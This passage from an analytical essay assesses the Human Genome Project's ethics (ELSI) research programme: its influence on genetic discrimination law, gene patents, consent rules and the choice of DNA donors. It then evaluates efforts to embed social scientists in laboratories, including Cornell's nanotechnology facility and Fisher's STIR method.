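On 30 April Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, appointed a committee to review the working group. The committee interviewed officials and past and present members of the group and held a public forum. It delivered its findings in December, in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, as the genome centre became in 1997.)

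The committee praised the group's work but described its task as "so broad and complex as to be confusing". The group had tackled national policy and given less advice about the grants than it might have. The committee noted serious concerns that the group lacked resources and independence, and that staff at the genome centre had failed to share essential information. It did not try to establish whether those complaints were justified, writing that this was "not necessary" because any new committee would need an open flow of information anyway.

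It made three recommendations:

1. A smaller committee of up to 12 experts, with one member of staff, should replace the working group. It would evaluate the ELSI grants and plan future research, and would advise the heads of the genome programmes.
2. The director of the NIH should coordinate work on the ethics of genetic research across all its institutes.
3. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, the cabinet member responsible for the NIH, should set up a public advisory committee on genetics policy in the secretary's own office.

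The committee wanted the research grants to stay within the genome project, close to the science. It thought a separate committee in the secretary's office should handle policy, because insurance and medical records fell outside the remit of an agency that sequenced DNA. It thought this second committee would be as independent as a body inside the government could be, but admitted that complete independence might be impossible.

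The remaining members of the working group resigned, expecting the new arrangement to replace them. The genome centre's council endorsed all three recommendations in February 1997, and the group's policy work ended.

### Removal or transfer?

Andrews believed that Collins wanted to curb the group's independence. On this reading, the review was a respectable way to get rid of a body that had begun to set its own agenda. The timing supports her. Two officials whom the group advised appointed the reviewers two months after its chair had resigned in protest at one of those officials. The reviewers left her main complaints unresolved.

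The other reading is that policy work moved to committees better placed to do it. Collins created a bioethics committee for the whole NIH in July 1997. The secretary set up a committee on genetic testing in 1998. Its successor had a wider remit, very close to the old working group's, and lasted until 2011. The case for such a move predated the dispute. The House committee had called for a separate commission in 1992, and that year Thomas Murray, a member of the working group, wrote that its experts lacked "the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done". The reviewers were also not obviously Collins's allies, since they included Hilgartner, who had studied the project's leaders as a critic.

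Dolan and colleagues leave readers to decide about Collins's motives, but they observe that few of the new bodies were truly independent of the NIH. Both readings seem partly right. The reviewers had good reasons to move policy out of the genome project, and probably would have recommended it whoever was in charge. But the change also relieved Collins of a group that could take public positions he disliked, and he had already shown with the anthology that he was willing to overrule it. The genome project's own advisers have had a much narrower job ever since:

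| Advisory body | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| ELSI working group | 1989–1997 | Suggested research topics, ran task forces and developed policy options |
| ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group | 1997–2000 | Reviewed the grants and planned research |
| ELSI Research Advisors | 2000–2012 | Advised the institute's council on the grants and on plans after sequencing |
| Genomics and Society Working Group | 2012–present | Advises the council on research priorities |

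In 2003 the ELSI Research Advisors described the institute as a funder of research with "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". They proposed that scholars produce knowledge and the institute's own policy office pass it on to policymakers. This gave the institute control over a step the working group had once handled itself.

### What the grants paid for afterwards

The grants programme kept its funding after the dispute. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the NIH had spent more than $58 million on it and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. The department later closed its smaller programme. When the planning group reviewed the grants in 2000, it found very few sociological, economic, legal or philosophical studies, and said that some scientists remained "indifferent or even hostile" to the research.

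The planning group thought that the NIH's standard type of grant might explain the gap. Another explanation, suggested by Dolan and colleagues, is that the institute wants doctors to use genomics and patients to accept it, so it may give low priority to research that does not serve those aims. They suspect that a new review would find many projects designed to recruit the public to the institute's cause. This is only a suspicion, but it deserves some weight because they work in the field the programme funds, and one of their institutions, a centre at Stanford, depends on that funding.

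The institute also began to fund some research closer to the science. From 2004 it supported centres where ethicists, lawyers and social scientists worked with geneticists, and later it required applicants to certain large clinical programmes to include ELSI research. But such research remained the exception. *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, NHGRI's guide for applicants, breaks down the $23.5 million the institute set aside in 2023. Research and training grants that scholars proposed themselves accounted for 71 per cent, while research embedded in other genomics projects accounted for 3 per cent, or $0.7 million.

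### The programme in 2026

In September 2025 the Genomics and Society Working Group discussed an analysis of more than 600 projects that the programme had funded over 35 years. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), dated 18 May, also describes the institute's struggle to reach its own researchers. The institute had lost its communications office staff, could not update its website, and did not know whether it would keep the site. The working group suggested using professional societies' mailing lists, journal articles and informal "office hours" instead.

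The group usually meets four times a year but had met only twice since its previous annual report. In January 2026 its members asked whether the government would appoint new members to the council they advise. They also wanted the NIH to define its terms more clearly, so that researchers could tell which projects fitted the administration's priorities. For example, universities were interpreting the rules on research into health disparities in very different ways. The members thought it essential that the institute tell scholars it still valued ELSI research and had money for it.

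On the same day as that report, NHGRI presented its council with a plan to renew the main grants. *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposes only minor changes to the wording of the existing calls. Scholars would still choose their own questions within four broad areas: how scientists design and carry out genomic research, how genomics enters health care, what people believe about genomics, and how institutions affect it. Larger projects could last up to five years and exploratory ones up to three.

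## What did the genome ethics programme change in law, medicine and research?

Supporters of the ELSI programme credit it with many achievements. Dolan and colleagues name a 1996 health insurance law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, a Supreme Court decision on gene patents, better consent forms, rules for sharing genomic data, and advice on whether to tell research participants what scientists find in their DNA. They call ELSI research an "upstream contributor" to some of these outcomes. This claim is modest but hard to test. Most of the list concerns what legislators, judges and doctors did with genetic knowledge, and very little concerns the genome project's own technical decisions, such as whose DNA to sequence.

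### Insurance and employment

The working group's task force on insurance had members from the industry, consumer groups and state governments. Drawing on grantees' research, it concluded in 1993 that the only secure protection against genetic discrimination was to stop health insurers from assessing individual applicants' risks at all. According to Juengst, Nancy Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton on the report between courses at an awards dinner, and the Clinton administration put its recommendations into the failed health reform bill of 1993. But Bill Clinton had already campaigned for universal coverage, so the report only gave him another argument for it.

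The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 stopped employers' health plans from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition in people with no diagnosis. The working group had called for wider protection in 1995, after a workshop with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a partnership of government and private organisations. The genome institute's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, which covers the programme's first five years, reports that legislators considered this advice while drafting several bills.

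Many others were working on the problem. Hanna lists efforts by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Institute of Medicine and the insurers' trade associations. Congress seems to have passed the 1996 act mainly so that workers could change jobs without losing their insurance, and the ELSI programme seems to deserve only a share of the credit for one clause. A stronger claim would require a draft without the clause and evidence that the working group's advice led to its addition.

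There is better evidence that the programme influenced employment law. In April 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act, to protect people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission refused, reasoning that a person who might become ill did not yet have a disability. Hanna notes that its final regulations included none of the group's recommendations. The commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department continued to argue about the question for three years. In March 1995 the commission reversed its position and issued guidance that the act covered discrimination based on genetic predisposition.

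We know the commission's earlier decision, and the ELSI programme's staff and grantees were among those who kept pressing it to change its mind, so the programme probably contributed to the change. However, the guidance did not bind the courts. Dolan and colleagues repeat a stronger claim, that the programme influenced Congress to extend the act, but the accounts by Juengst and NHGRI describe only a new interpretation by the commission.

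### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

The 2008 act forbids health insurers to use genetic information, including family history, to refuse cover or set premiums. Employers with 15 or more workers may not use it in decisions about hiring, dismissal or promotion. The act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it protects people who might develop a disease but not those who already have symptoms.

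In 1995, Louise Slaughter, a congresswoman from New York, introduced a bill on genetic discrimination in health insurance. The Senate passed broader bills without opposition in 2003 and 2005, but House leaders never held a vote on them. Business groups feared lawsuits and argued that existing laws were adequate. After Democrats took control of the House in 2007, the final version of the bill passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1.

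Opponents could also point out that few people seemed to have suffered this kind of discrimination. The official review of the grants, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications* (2000), found relatively few documented cases. The best-known evidence was a 1992 study by the geneticist Paul Billings, funded by the Department of Energy, but critics disputed its methods. With another ELSI grant, the law professor Mark Hall found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using the results of predictive genetic tests, even in states with no law against it. Grantees were evidently free to publish findings that weakened the case for a law their funder wanted.

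Supporters of the act increasingly made a different argument, that fear of discrimination was keeping people from taking tests and joining studies. Francis Collins, as director of the genome institute, campaigned for the act alongside a coalition of patients' groups. The ELSI programme helped define the problem and suggested remedies early on. But its recommendations had been available for more than a decade, and the change of control in the House explains the act's timing much better. Benowitz, in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, reports that Billings was disappointed with the programme well before the act passed and thought it had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena".

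### Gene patents

Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, genes in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In a 2013 case over these patents, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company cannot patent a natural piece of DNA merely because it has isolated it. The Court still allowed patents on DNA that laboratories make by copying a gene's edited RNA. Dolan and colleagues argue that ELSI findings informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the case.

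ELSI research did reach the committee through a centre at Duke University, which had an ELSI grant and wrote case studies of gene patents for the committee. Cook-Deegan, the former member of the working group, led the centre. In 2010 the committee recommended protecting researchers and providers of genetic tests from patent lawsuits.

It is much less clear that the judges needed this evidence. They applied an old rule that nobody can patent a product of nature, whether or not the patent raises prices or keeps patients from being tested. The American Civil Liberties Union deserves more credit for the result, since it organised the lawsuit with doctors, scientists and patients as plaintiffs. So does the Justice Department, which argued against patents on isolated genes even though the patent office had granted them for years. The case studies did fill a gap, because the original working group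 had overlooked patents, and in 2000 the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group still thought the programme had neglected commercial interests in genetics.

### Genetic tests in medicine

The programme had a more direct effect on how doctors introduced genetic tests. After scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, doctors had to decide whether to offer everyone a test for carriers, who are healthy but can pass the disease on to their children. The eight trials that the working group had persuaded the NIH to fund began in 1992. In these trials, fewer people wanted the test than experts had expected, videos and brochures were enough to explain it, and most people who took it did not become unduly anxious.

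Hanna thought these trials came too late and predicted that their results would contribute little to policy. By the time they started, the test was becoming cheaper and more accurate, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected it to enter routine practice soon. But in 1997 an independent NIH panel examined the results before recommending how to offer the test, and professional bodies then worked on guidelines for doctors. The trials probably influenced how doctors explained carrier testing, though they did not decide whether it would spread.

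Hanna and Juengst agree that the programme changed what other medical researchers measured. Earlier studies of new tests had concentrated on safety and accuracy, whereas the programme's studies also measured how the results affected people's feelings and families. Other NIH institutes, including the National Cancer Institute, adopted the practice. This is the programme's clearest success in getting people to use social science methods.

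A later group of studies, on cancer risk, was better timed because the programme invited proposals before anyone had found the first breast cancer gene. Fifteen research teams began meeting as a consortium in 1994, and in 1997 they published recommendations on the care of people with inherited risks of breast, ovarian and colon cancer. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group judged that this guidance "would almost certainly not have occurred", or would have been less thorough, without the consortium. Doctors would still have had some guidance, because the American Society of Clinical Oncology had issued its own statement on genetic testing for cancer risk in 1996. But the consortium's teams had experience with patients that few others had, so the claim about thoroughness is believable.

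### Consent, data and results

Juengst's favourite success concerned studies that trace a disease through a family. In February 1991 scientists and patients' groups raised questions that the federal research rules did not cover. Could a scientist ask one relative to recruit another? Should a journal publish a family tree in which people might recognise themselves? Were participants entitled to early results that might turn out to be wrong? A meeting in June 1992 showed that research teams had each invented their own, conflicting answers.

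The NIH office that interpreted the federal rules then held a workshop with geneticists, ethicists and ELSI grantees. In 1993 it added a chapter on genetics to the guidebook it sent to every institutional review board, the committees at American universities and hospitals that approve research on people. Juengst reports that rumours alone of new guidance led Johns Hopkins University and the University of Utah to adopt stricter policies. An alliance of patients' groups turned the chapter into questions that families could ask researchers.

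This is good evidence that the programme influenced research practice. The guidebook had not covered genetics before, and we can trace the questions from the first conference to the printed chapter. Patients and scientists had raised those questions, though, so the programme deserves credit mainly for paying for the meetings and bringing the right people together. Hanna, who criticised the programme in most respects, praised this work.

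Consent for research on stored blood and tissue was more controversial. After a joint workshop with the Centers for Disease Control, ELSI scholars and others published recommendations in 1995 that called for consent in many cases where researchers had never asked for it. David Korn argued in a rebuttal, included in an Online Ethics Center reading list, that stricter protections could obstruct valuable medical research. By 2000, according to the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, many of the recommendations were becoming standard. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had by then published its own guidance on stored tissue (Federal Register, *Notice of Publication of the Executive Summary of the Report*, 1999), so the ELSI programme was not the only source of pressure.

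The genome project's most important rule on sharing data came from the scientists. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the leaders of the sequencing laboratories agreed to release new sequence publicly, preferably within 24 hours. They wanted other scientists to be able to use the data at once, and many also wanted to discourage patents.

ELSI scholars had more influence on later rules that protect people whose DNA is in a database. Dolan and colleagues credit them with contributing to the NIH's 2007 policy for studies that compare many people's genomes to find variants linked to disease. The policy made researchers apply for access to individual records but left summary statistics open to everyone. Scholars had been warning about privacy for years, but the NIH kept these statistics open until a team led by the geneticists Nils Homer and David Craig showed in 2008 how to tell whether a particular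 person's DNA was included in them. The NIH then quickly restricted access to the statistics too.

The programme's influence is harder to judge on the return of results, the question of whether researchers should tell participants what they find. ELSI grants paid for much of the analysis, including detailed recommendations from a group led by the law professor Susan Wolf. But researchers would have faced the question anyway once sequencing became cheap, because a scientist who reads a whole genome to study one disease may find a dangerous mutation linked to another. Medical geneticists also had their own debate about what to tell patients. Dolan and colleagues list "analysis and recommendations" as the achievement, which is accurate but doesn't show that any laboratory changed its practice.

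### Whose DNA did the project sequence?

The rules for choosing DNA donors are the most likely case of the ethics programme influencing the genome project itself. For years, genome scientists thought it naive of outsiders to ask whose genome they were sequencing. A government scientist quoted in *Whose genome is it, anyway?* recalled that "we chuckle as we explain" that the DNA would be a mosaic from many anonymous people. Bruce Birren, who prepared DNA for sequencing, admitted, "We spent many years pooh-poohing the question".

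As large-scale sequencing approached, scientists noticed that the mosaic did not exist. The National Academies' *Privacy Issues in Biomedical and Clinical Research* (1998) reports that almost all the available DNA came from three men and a woman. People knew who at least two of them were, because those donors worked at laboratories that supplied the DNA. Apparently nobody had told at least two of the four that their sequence would become public, and one of those two had since died. But researchers had spent years turning this DNA into libraries, which are large collections of copied fragments ready for sequencing, and starting again with new donors would be slow and expensive.

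On 19 August 1996 Francis Collins and Ari Patrinos, the heads of the two American genome programmes, issued guidance to their laboratories. Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996) summarises it in five principles:

- Take the first complete human sequence from several donors.
- Let donors make an informed decision without pressure.
- Protect their privacy.
- Get approval from an institutional review board before starting.
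- Quickly introduce new libraries that meet these standards.

The guidance changed where the DNA came from. Most of the existing libraries had failed the new standards, though the laboratories would otherwise have had good reason to keep using them. In the spring of 1997, 10 men and 10 women answered a call for volunteers at the Roswell Park cancer centre in Buffalo, New York, and the centre made new libraries from some of their blood. Replacing the old libraries was expensive, and it counts as a changed decision on the five-level scale.

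It is harder to say who changed it. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group credits staff at the two agencies, who worked with the researchers, and does not link the guidance to any particular study. Federal rules already required consent for research on people, and the agencies had good reason to fear a scandal. The ELSI programme had made consent a familiar subject, and its earlier work on family studies probably helped, but there is no evidence that a social scientist's findings were decisive.

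The new rules then failed one of the project's DNA donors. The journalist Ashley Smart reported in Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024) that the consent form for volunteers in Buffalo stated, "we expect that no more than 10% of the eventual DNA sequence" would come from any one of them. Nearly 75 per cent of the draft sequence published in 2001 came from a single man, known as RP11. Nobody ever told him, according to WRVO (2024), a public radio station that broadcast an interview with Smart.

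The scientists involved still disagree about why the project used so much of his DNA. Speed may have been part of the reason, because from 1998 the project was competing with Celera, a private company that had promised to sequence the genome sooner, and switching to another donor's library would have taken time. The man has remained anonymous, and the form gave the 10 per cent figure as an expectation, not a guarantee, but the figure was still part of what he had agreed to. Using several donors was also supposed to make it difficult for anyone, including a donor, to recognise one person in the published sequence. Collins has expressed regret over how the project obtained one of its earlier samples, saying, "That's not the way it should have been done" (quoted in Undark, *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research*, 2024).

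ELSI work also affected research on how people's genomes differ. In the early 1990s population geneticists proposed a Human Genome Diversity Project, which would collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. Bill Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted at a 1993 planning workshop that many people in poorer countries would object. The NIH and the Department of Energy declined to support the project until its leaders had better relations with the people they wanted to study. Juengst presents this as a case of ethics restraining science. However, indigenous organisations were campaigning fiercely against the proposal, and the agencies might have withheld support even without Schneider's warning.

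When the NIH later created its own collection of DNA for finding common variants, ELSI staff and scholars helped write the rules. The samples came from 450 Americans of varied ancestry, and the NIH removed the labels that linked each sample to an ethnic group. Removing the labels limited what scientists could do with the collection, so it may be a better example of ELSI's influence than the Buffalo libraries.

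There is no comparable evidence that the ethics programme changed the speed of sequencing. In the mid-1980s the biologist David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* attributes the much earlier finish to better machines and competition from Celera. When the project brought its deadline forward, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group warned that ethical problems would arise sooner than expected and called for more research on them, but did not suggest slowing the sequencing. Hanna found only one grant for research on the project's effects on science itself, which provided $100,000 for a study of ties between universities and industry.

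### A missed opportunity or an "un-commission"?

Hanna called the programme "a missed opportunity" in 1995. Her model was the President's Commission, a national ethics body of the early 1980s. Its 1982 report on gene therapy distinguished treating a patient's own cells from making changes the patient's children would inherit. Once politicians understood that treating a patient's own cells was much like any other treatment, Congress dropped plans for restrictive laws, and an NIH committee took up the commission's recommendation that it review proposed experiments. Hanna wanted the ELSI programme to publish readable summaries of its findings in the same way, and to be "in front of, not behind, an issue".

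Juengst replied in 1996 that no single body could deal with insurers, doctors, journal editors and research committees at once, but that the scholars in his "un-commission" could approach each separately. His evidence was the rules for family studies, which had started with a topic missing from the programme's official list. He also doubted that commissions lasted long enough to be useful. Congress's ethics committee had collapsed over abortion without issuing a report. He thought many people who complained that the programme lacked a route to policy were really campaigning for a new national commission.

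Both had a stake in the argument, since Juengst had run the programme and Hanna was writing for an Institute of Medicine study of how the country should make decisions on bioethics. But their examples agree more than their conclusions do. Juengst's example of success depended on a government office that could get new guidance to every review board in the country. The working group also got results from the employment commission, which could reinterpret a law by itself. The programme did worst when it needed Congress to act. Juengst was right that independent scholars could find the problems, but, as Hanna said, they needed someone with authority to take up their answers.

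In a later official review, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group counted about 625 products from the grants by 2000, including articles, books, television series and museum exhibits. It admitted that it was still often hard to connect a scholar's work with a change in policy. Neither funding agency had a system for tracking what scholars published after their grants ended, which is when most findings appear. The reviewers blamed the indifference or hostility of some scientists partly on a lack of contact with ELSI research. They noted that the annual meeting of genome sequencing scientists at Cold Spring Harbor, where ELSI researchers could have met them, included little on ethics.

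In 2005 the programme's advisers said it still faced "persistent challenges", including integrating more closely with genome research and making better use of findings in policy. They also concluded that a grants programme inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of presenting effective policy recommendations on the full range of problems. A review of grants, such as the recent analysis of 35 years of ELSI projects, starts from the work the programme funded, so it can easily overlook other causes of a decision.

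The medical geneticist Wylie Burke, who had led the cancer consortium's work on follow-up care, and several colleagues later concluded from their experience at ELSI research centres, however, that such programmes should not be required to show a direct effect on science or health policy. The requirement would favour questions with quick, practical answers, and might discourage research that criticised genomics or took years to influence anyone. Dolan and colleagues agree, but they want the funder to say who should turn findings into policy. If the funder expects scholars to do it, they argue, it should train and support them, and otherwise it should give the task to somebody else.

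This would help with findings that nobody has used. It would not have been enough in Buffalo, where the agencies had already issued guidance and the consent form contained the figure. The volunteers there needed someone with the authority to make the laboratories switch donors when RP11's share passed 10 per cent.

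## Did placing social scientists inside laboratories work better than funding them from outside?

The genome project funded scholars to study consent, but they had no part in deciding which donor's DNA to sequence next. Many critics thought this distance was the ELSI programme's main fault. Stavrianakis (2015), in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, reports that the designers of a later project thought ELSI scholars had worked "downstream" of the science and outside it, where they could do little more than point out issues. Their remedy was to put a social scientist or philosopher in the laboratory, where she could raise questions before the researchers had made their decisions.

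Research funders in the United States and Europe took up the idea under the name "integration". Nydal (2015) observes in *Why is integration so difficult* that funders had high hopes for it but few examples of how to do it, and that scholars strongly disagreed about what the word meant.

### What Congress asked for

The first large test came in nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few billionths of a metre across. In 2000 the Clinton administration set up a National Nanotechnology Initiative to speed up research. In May 2003 the philosopher Davis Baird told a Senate committee, "Ethicists need to go into the lab to understand what's possible." The same year, Congress passed a nanotechnology research law that called for integrating research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with the technical work "insofar as possible". Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in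 *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*, quote Baird's testimony as the case for placing ethicists in labs, which they later tried themselves.

Congress did not specify who should identify these concerns or pay for the research. It also had two aims that could conflict, which *Legislating the Laboratory* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) calls promotion and precaution. Two architects of the initiative, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, had already said they expected social scientists to respect the engineers' "professional integrity", speak for the public interest, and help prevent "debilitating public controversies" (quoted in *Caring for nanotechnology*, Viseu, 2015). This leaves little room for a social scientist who concludes that a project is a bad idea.

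The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, put the policy into practice through its grants. In 2003 it invited bids to run a national network of shared nanotechnology facilities. Applicants had to list the social and ethical issues they considered most important and explain how their engineers would cooperate with people who studied those issues. Cornell led the winning bid, which promised to embed several social scientists in the network.

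### Three years at Cornell

Ana Viseu moved to Cornell in December 2004, soon after finishing her doctorate, and became the in-house social scientist at its NanoScale Facility. Her field was science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers work and how society affects what they do. The facility paid her salary. It had about 30 full-time staff and made more than $100 million worth of equipment available to outside researchers, known as users.

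At Viseu's job interview, the director asked whether it was too early to study the social and ethical implications of nanotechnology, and then asked her what those implications were. She replied that nobody could name them without studying the field first. She hoped to observe how the facility worked and to develop new ways of working with its staff. At her first meeting, she was introduced as the "ethics coordinator" and had to explain that she was not an ethicist and did not intend to judge anyone.

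Her duties included leading tours of the cleanroom, helping to organise events and attending weekly staff meetings. She also maintained a website about the network's work on social and ethical issues. Its main feature was a database of publications, which she thought pointless because other groups were already compiling better ones, but her managers insisted on it. When they reported on her work to the NSF for its yearly evaluations, they put the website first, and a bigger database suggested a stronger commitment.

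To understand the work, Viseu spent three nights in the cleanroom learning to make tiny structures. Her colleagues became warmer and complimented her on how well she wore the protective suit. The director was pleased too, and decided to report her visit as outreach, the facility's term for educating the public.

The staff were less pleased when Viseu gave an opinion on how they did their jobs. At a meeting about making training videos to prevent accidents with the machines, she suggested asking users what they found difficult. After an awkward silence, someone said there were many problems with that idea. The manager conceded that they could perhaps talk to "accommodating" users, who were probably not the ones having trouble.

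The director also objected when she and her academic adviser sent summer students two readings on how science involves politics and diplomacy. He compared the readings to old mathematics lessons that taught children the language of mathematics when they needed to learn that two plus two equals four. She later gave a talk based on what she had seen at the facility, including disagreements over what counted as contamination. At the next staff meeting, the director said she was writing everything down and people should be careful what they said.

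Viseu calls her job care work, a term feminist scholars use for looking after others, which women do more often than men and employers tend to undervalue. The facility had assigned her to look after the social side of nanotechnology so that everyone else could carry on as before. She was supposed to "observe but not disturb". She thinks the job was harder because she was young, had no permanent post and was the only social scientist there.

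She reports no technical decision that changed because of her. We have only her account, and the director had some reason to be impatient, because the NSF had required the facility to list its main social and ethical issues, and she was hired for that purpose but told him that such a list was a mistake. The facility also had few research decisions for her to influence, since users brought their own projects. Her managers valued her enough to ask her to stay another six months when she found a new job in 2007, but they refused to give her a copy of the grant proposal that had created her post.

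People in industry often complained that ethnography was too slow. In *Questioning Interdisciplinarity*, Doubleday and Viseu complain instead that having to contribute something tangible right away damaged their research on laboratories.

### Asking engineers about their decisions

Erik Fisher, who came from the humanities, tried a narrower approach at the University of Colorado. Roop Mahajan, an engineer who worked on heat and nanotechnology, encouraged him to join his laboratory. Over 33 months Fisher developed a method called socio-technical integration research, or STIR. A visiting scholar, who may be a social scientist or a philosopher, usually spends 12 weeks in a laboratory and meets the same few researchers regularly. At each meeting they discuss a decision that the researcher is facing and fill in a sheet of paper divided into four parts:

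- **Opportunity.** What has come up that calls for a decision?
- **Considerations.** What matters in making it, such as cost, safety or a supervisor's wishes?
- **Alternatives.** What else could the researcher do?
- **Outcomes.** What did the researcher choose, and which considerations settled it?

The scholar and the researcher go through the questions again as the work progresses. In a presentation, Fisher summed up the purpose as "Can decisions be otherwise?" The scholar makes no recommendations, and the researcher is free to change nothing. Fisher calls any resulting adjustment "midstream modulation", because it happens after a project has started but before there is a product.

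*From Affect to Action* (Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein, 2020) reports that when a social scientist explained the plan to the Colorado laboratory, a senior researcher asked how he could be sure it would not be "midstream manipulation", and the room burst out laughing. The researcher had a point, because a scholar who only asks questions still chooses which ones to ask, and can keep asking about a decision she dislikes.

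Fisher's standard example began when a doctoral student remarked that a material in his experiment was "messy". The head of the laboratory had designed the experiment and specified only that material. Over several weeks, Fisher and the student discussed the reasons for using it, what else mattered and what might replace it, and the student switched to a different material. Stavrianakis, who heard the story from Fisher while training for the project, says that the replacement was better for both the experiment and the environment, and that it opened a new line of research for the laboratory. Gorman and colleagues describe what seems to be the same case. In their version, the student replaced a key compound with a related one that nobody had thought of trying, which gave a higher yield and left less dirt on the instruments.

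This is good evidence of influence, because we know what the original design specified and that the student had been using it. On the five-level scale, this was a change to a detail, though it turned out to be valuable. The new compound did the same job better, so nobody had to give anything up. A curious engineer in the same lab might have achieved as much by asking the same questions. A summary of this first study in *Nanotechnology and Society* mentions only one researcher who changed any decisions as a result, though that researcher changed several.

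### Thirty studies in thirteen countries

The NSF then paid Arizona State University, where Fisher had moved, to try the method elsewhere. The original plan was for ten doctoral students to visit two laboratories each. The project eventually covered 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. In his final report to the NSF, Fisher counted how many studies had recorded three kinds of effect:

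| Recorded effect | Share of the 30 studies |
|---|---|
| Researchers saw their work differently | 93% |
| Researchers deliberated more about values | 83% |
| Researchers adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research | 66% |

The visiting scholars chose how closely to follow the protocol. Eleven used it frequently, 11 infrequently and eight not at all. All of the frequent users and most of the infrequent users recorded a change in laboratory practice, but none of the non-users did.

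The changes varied widely in importance. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2012), an annual report on the project, describes a laboratory where several people began to wear lab coats again after the philosopher Daan Schuurbiers asked about safety in a presentation. One of them had already been thinking of doing so. In Britain, a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates found nothing in the wet part of the cycle and switched to the dry part, an option that had come up in an earlier session with his visitor. In Canada, a genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

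The most interesting case concerned a researcher in an environmental engineering laboratory who was throwing nanomaterials out with the ordinary rubbish. When the visiting scholar, Bastien Miorin, raised the subject, the researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might worry. Soon afterwards he stopped using the ordinary bins and called a meeting to decide whether the material was hazardous. The group could not settle the question, and the researcher concluded that such discussions could reveal gaps in policy. This case is more persuasive than the story of the messy material because the researcher had at first resisted the discussion, thinking it was slowing his research.

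The main weakness of this evidence is that the people who carried out the interventions also reported the results. The scholars recorded whether their own visits had made a difference, and Fisher, who had invented the method, summarised their findings for the agency that had paid for the work. Follow-up interviews by somebody else would be more convincing. The annual report does include the opinion of one laboratory director, who said a year and a half after Schuurbiers's visit that the only changes to last were those that fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research.

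The comparison between scholars who used the protocol and those who did not may also exaggerate the protocol's effect. Regular sessions are easier to hold in a friendly laboratory, and friendly researchers may be more willing to try something new. Scholars who filled in a sheet about decisions every week were also more likely to notice when a decision changed. Laboratories adjust their procedures all the time, and Fisher describes no comparison group of laboratories without a visitor, so we can't tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

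### Doubts from inside the project

Stavrianakis, one of the ten doctoral students, came to doubt that the method worked. In Basel he used the protocol more than a hundred times in a laboratory that engineered bacteria and enzymes. A researcher there, whom he calls Giovanni, was trying to produce an ingredient for an antibiotic against drug-resistant infections, but few pharmaceutical companies wanted to invest in antibiotics. Under "alternatives" on the protocol sheet, Giovanni suggested making enough of the drug for clinical trials, or approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked on acne. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later Giovanni told him that he had taken a job with a large pharmaceutical company.

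Giovanni had fully understood his situation without help. Stavrianakis concluded that the sessions let scientists see their own goals more clearly but gave them no reason to question those goals. The method made this likely, because Fisher wanted to "give the lie" to the belief that social scientists slow research down, and so had a reason to favour changes that made research faster or better. His final report mentions a laboratory that cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process.

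Fisher also had doubts. At a workshop in 2010, Schuurbiers presented conversations in which researchers had reflected on the values behind their work. One student had decided to put a mouse gene, rather than a human one, into a mouse because the source of the gene was "a bit ethical". Fisher found this potentially interesting but wanted to know what had come of it. "If there are consequences, I care," he said. On another occasion he worried that the project might only be "doing the modern project better", helping scientists pursue the aims they already had.

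More recent studies have also changed how researchers think, but it is hard to tell whether their practice changed too. In 2018 Mareike Smolka joined a team in France that was testing whether meditation helps older people stay healthy. The team used video clips of suffering to measure emotional responses, and Smolka noticed that the most upsetting clips mostly showed disabled people and scenes from Africa and the Arab world. The researchers first answered that an ethics committee had approved the clips. After she raised the subject several times, they agreed that the selection might be biased and suggested that adding other clips could correct this. Smolka and colleagues report that the team would take possible biases into account in its analysis, but they do not report that it changed the clips.

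In the same paper, Alexandra Hausstein describes her visits to scientists who were developing a method of 3D printing with molecules. They said that they did basic research and did not feel responsible for its applications. She decided to stop asking about effects on society, and the sessions became more comfortable. Smolka and colleagues class the resulting cooperation between her and the scientists as a deliberate change in practice, a standard by which almost any visit that ends on good terms would count as a success.

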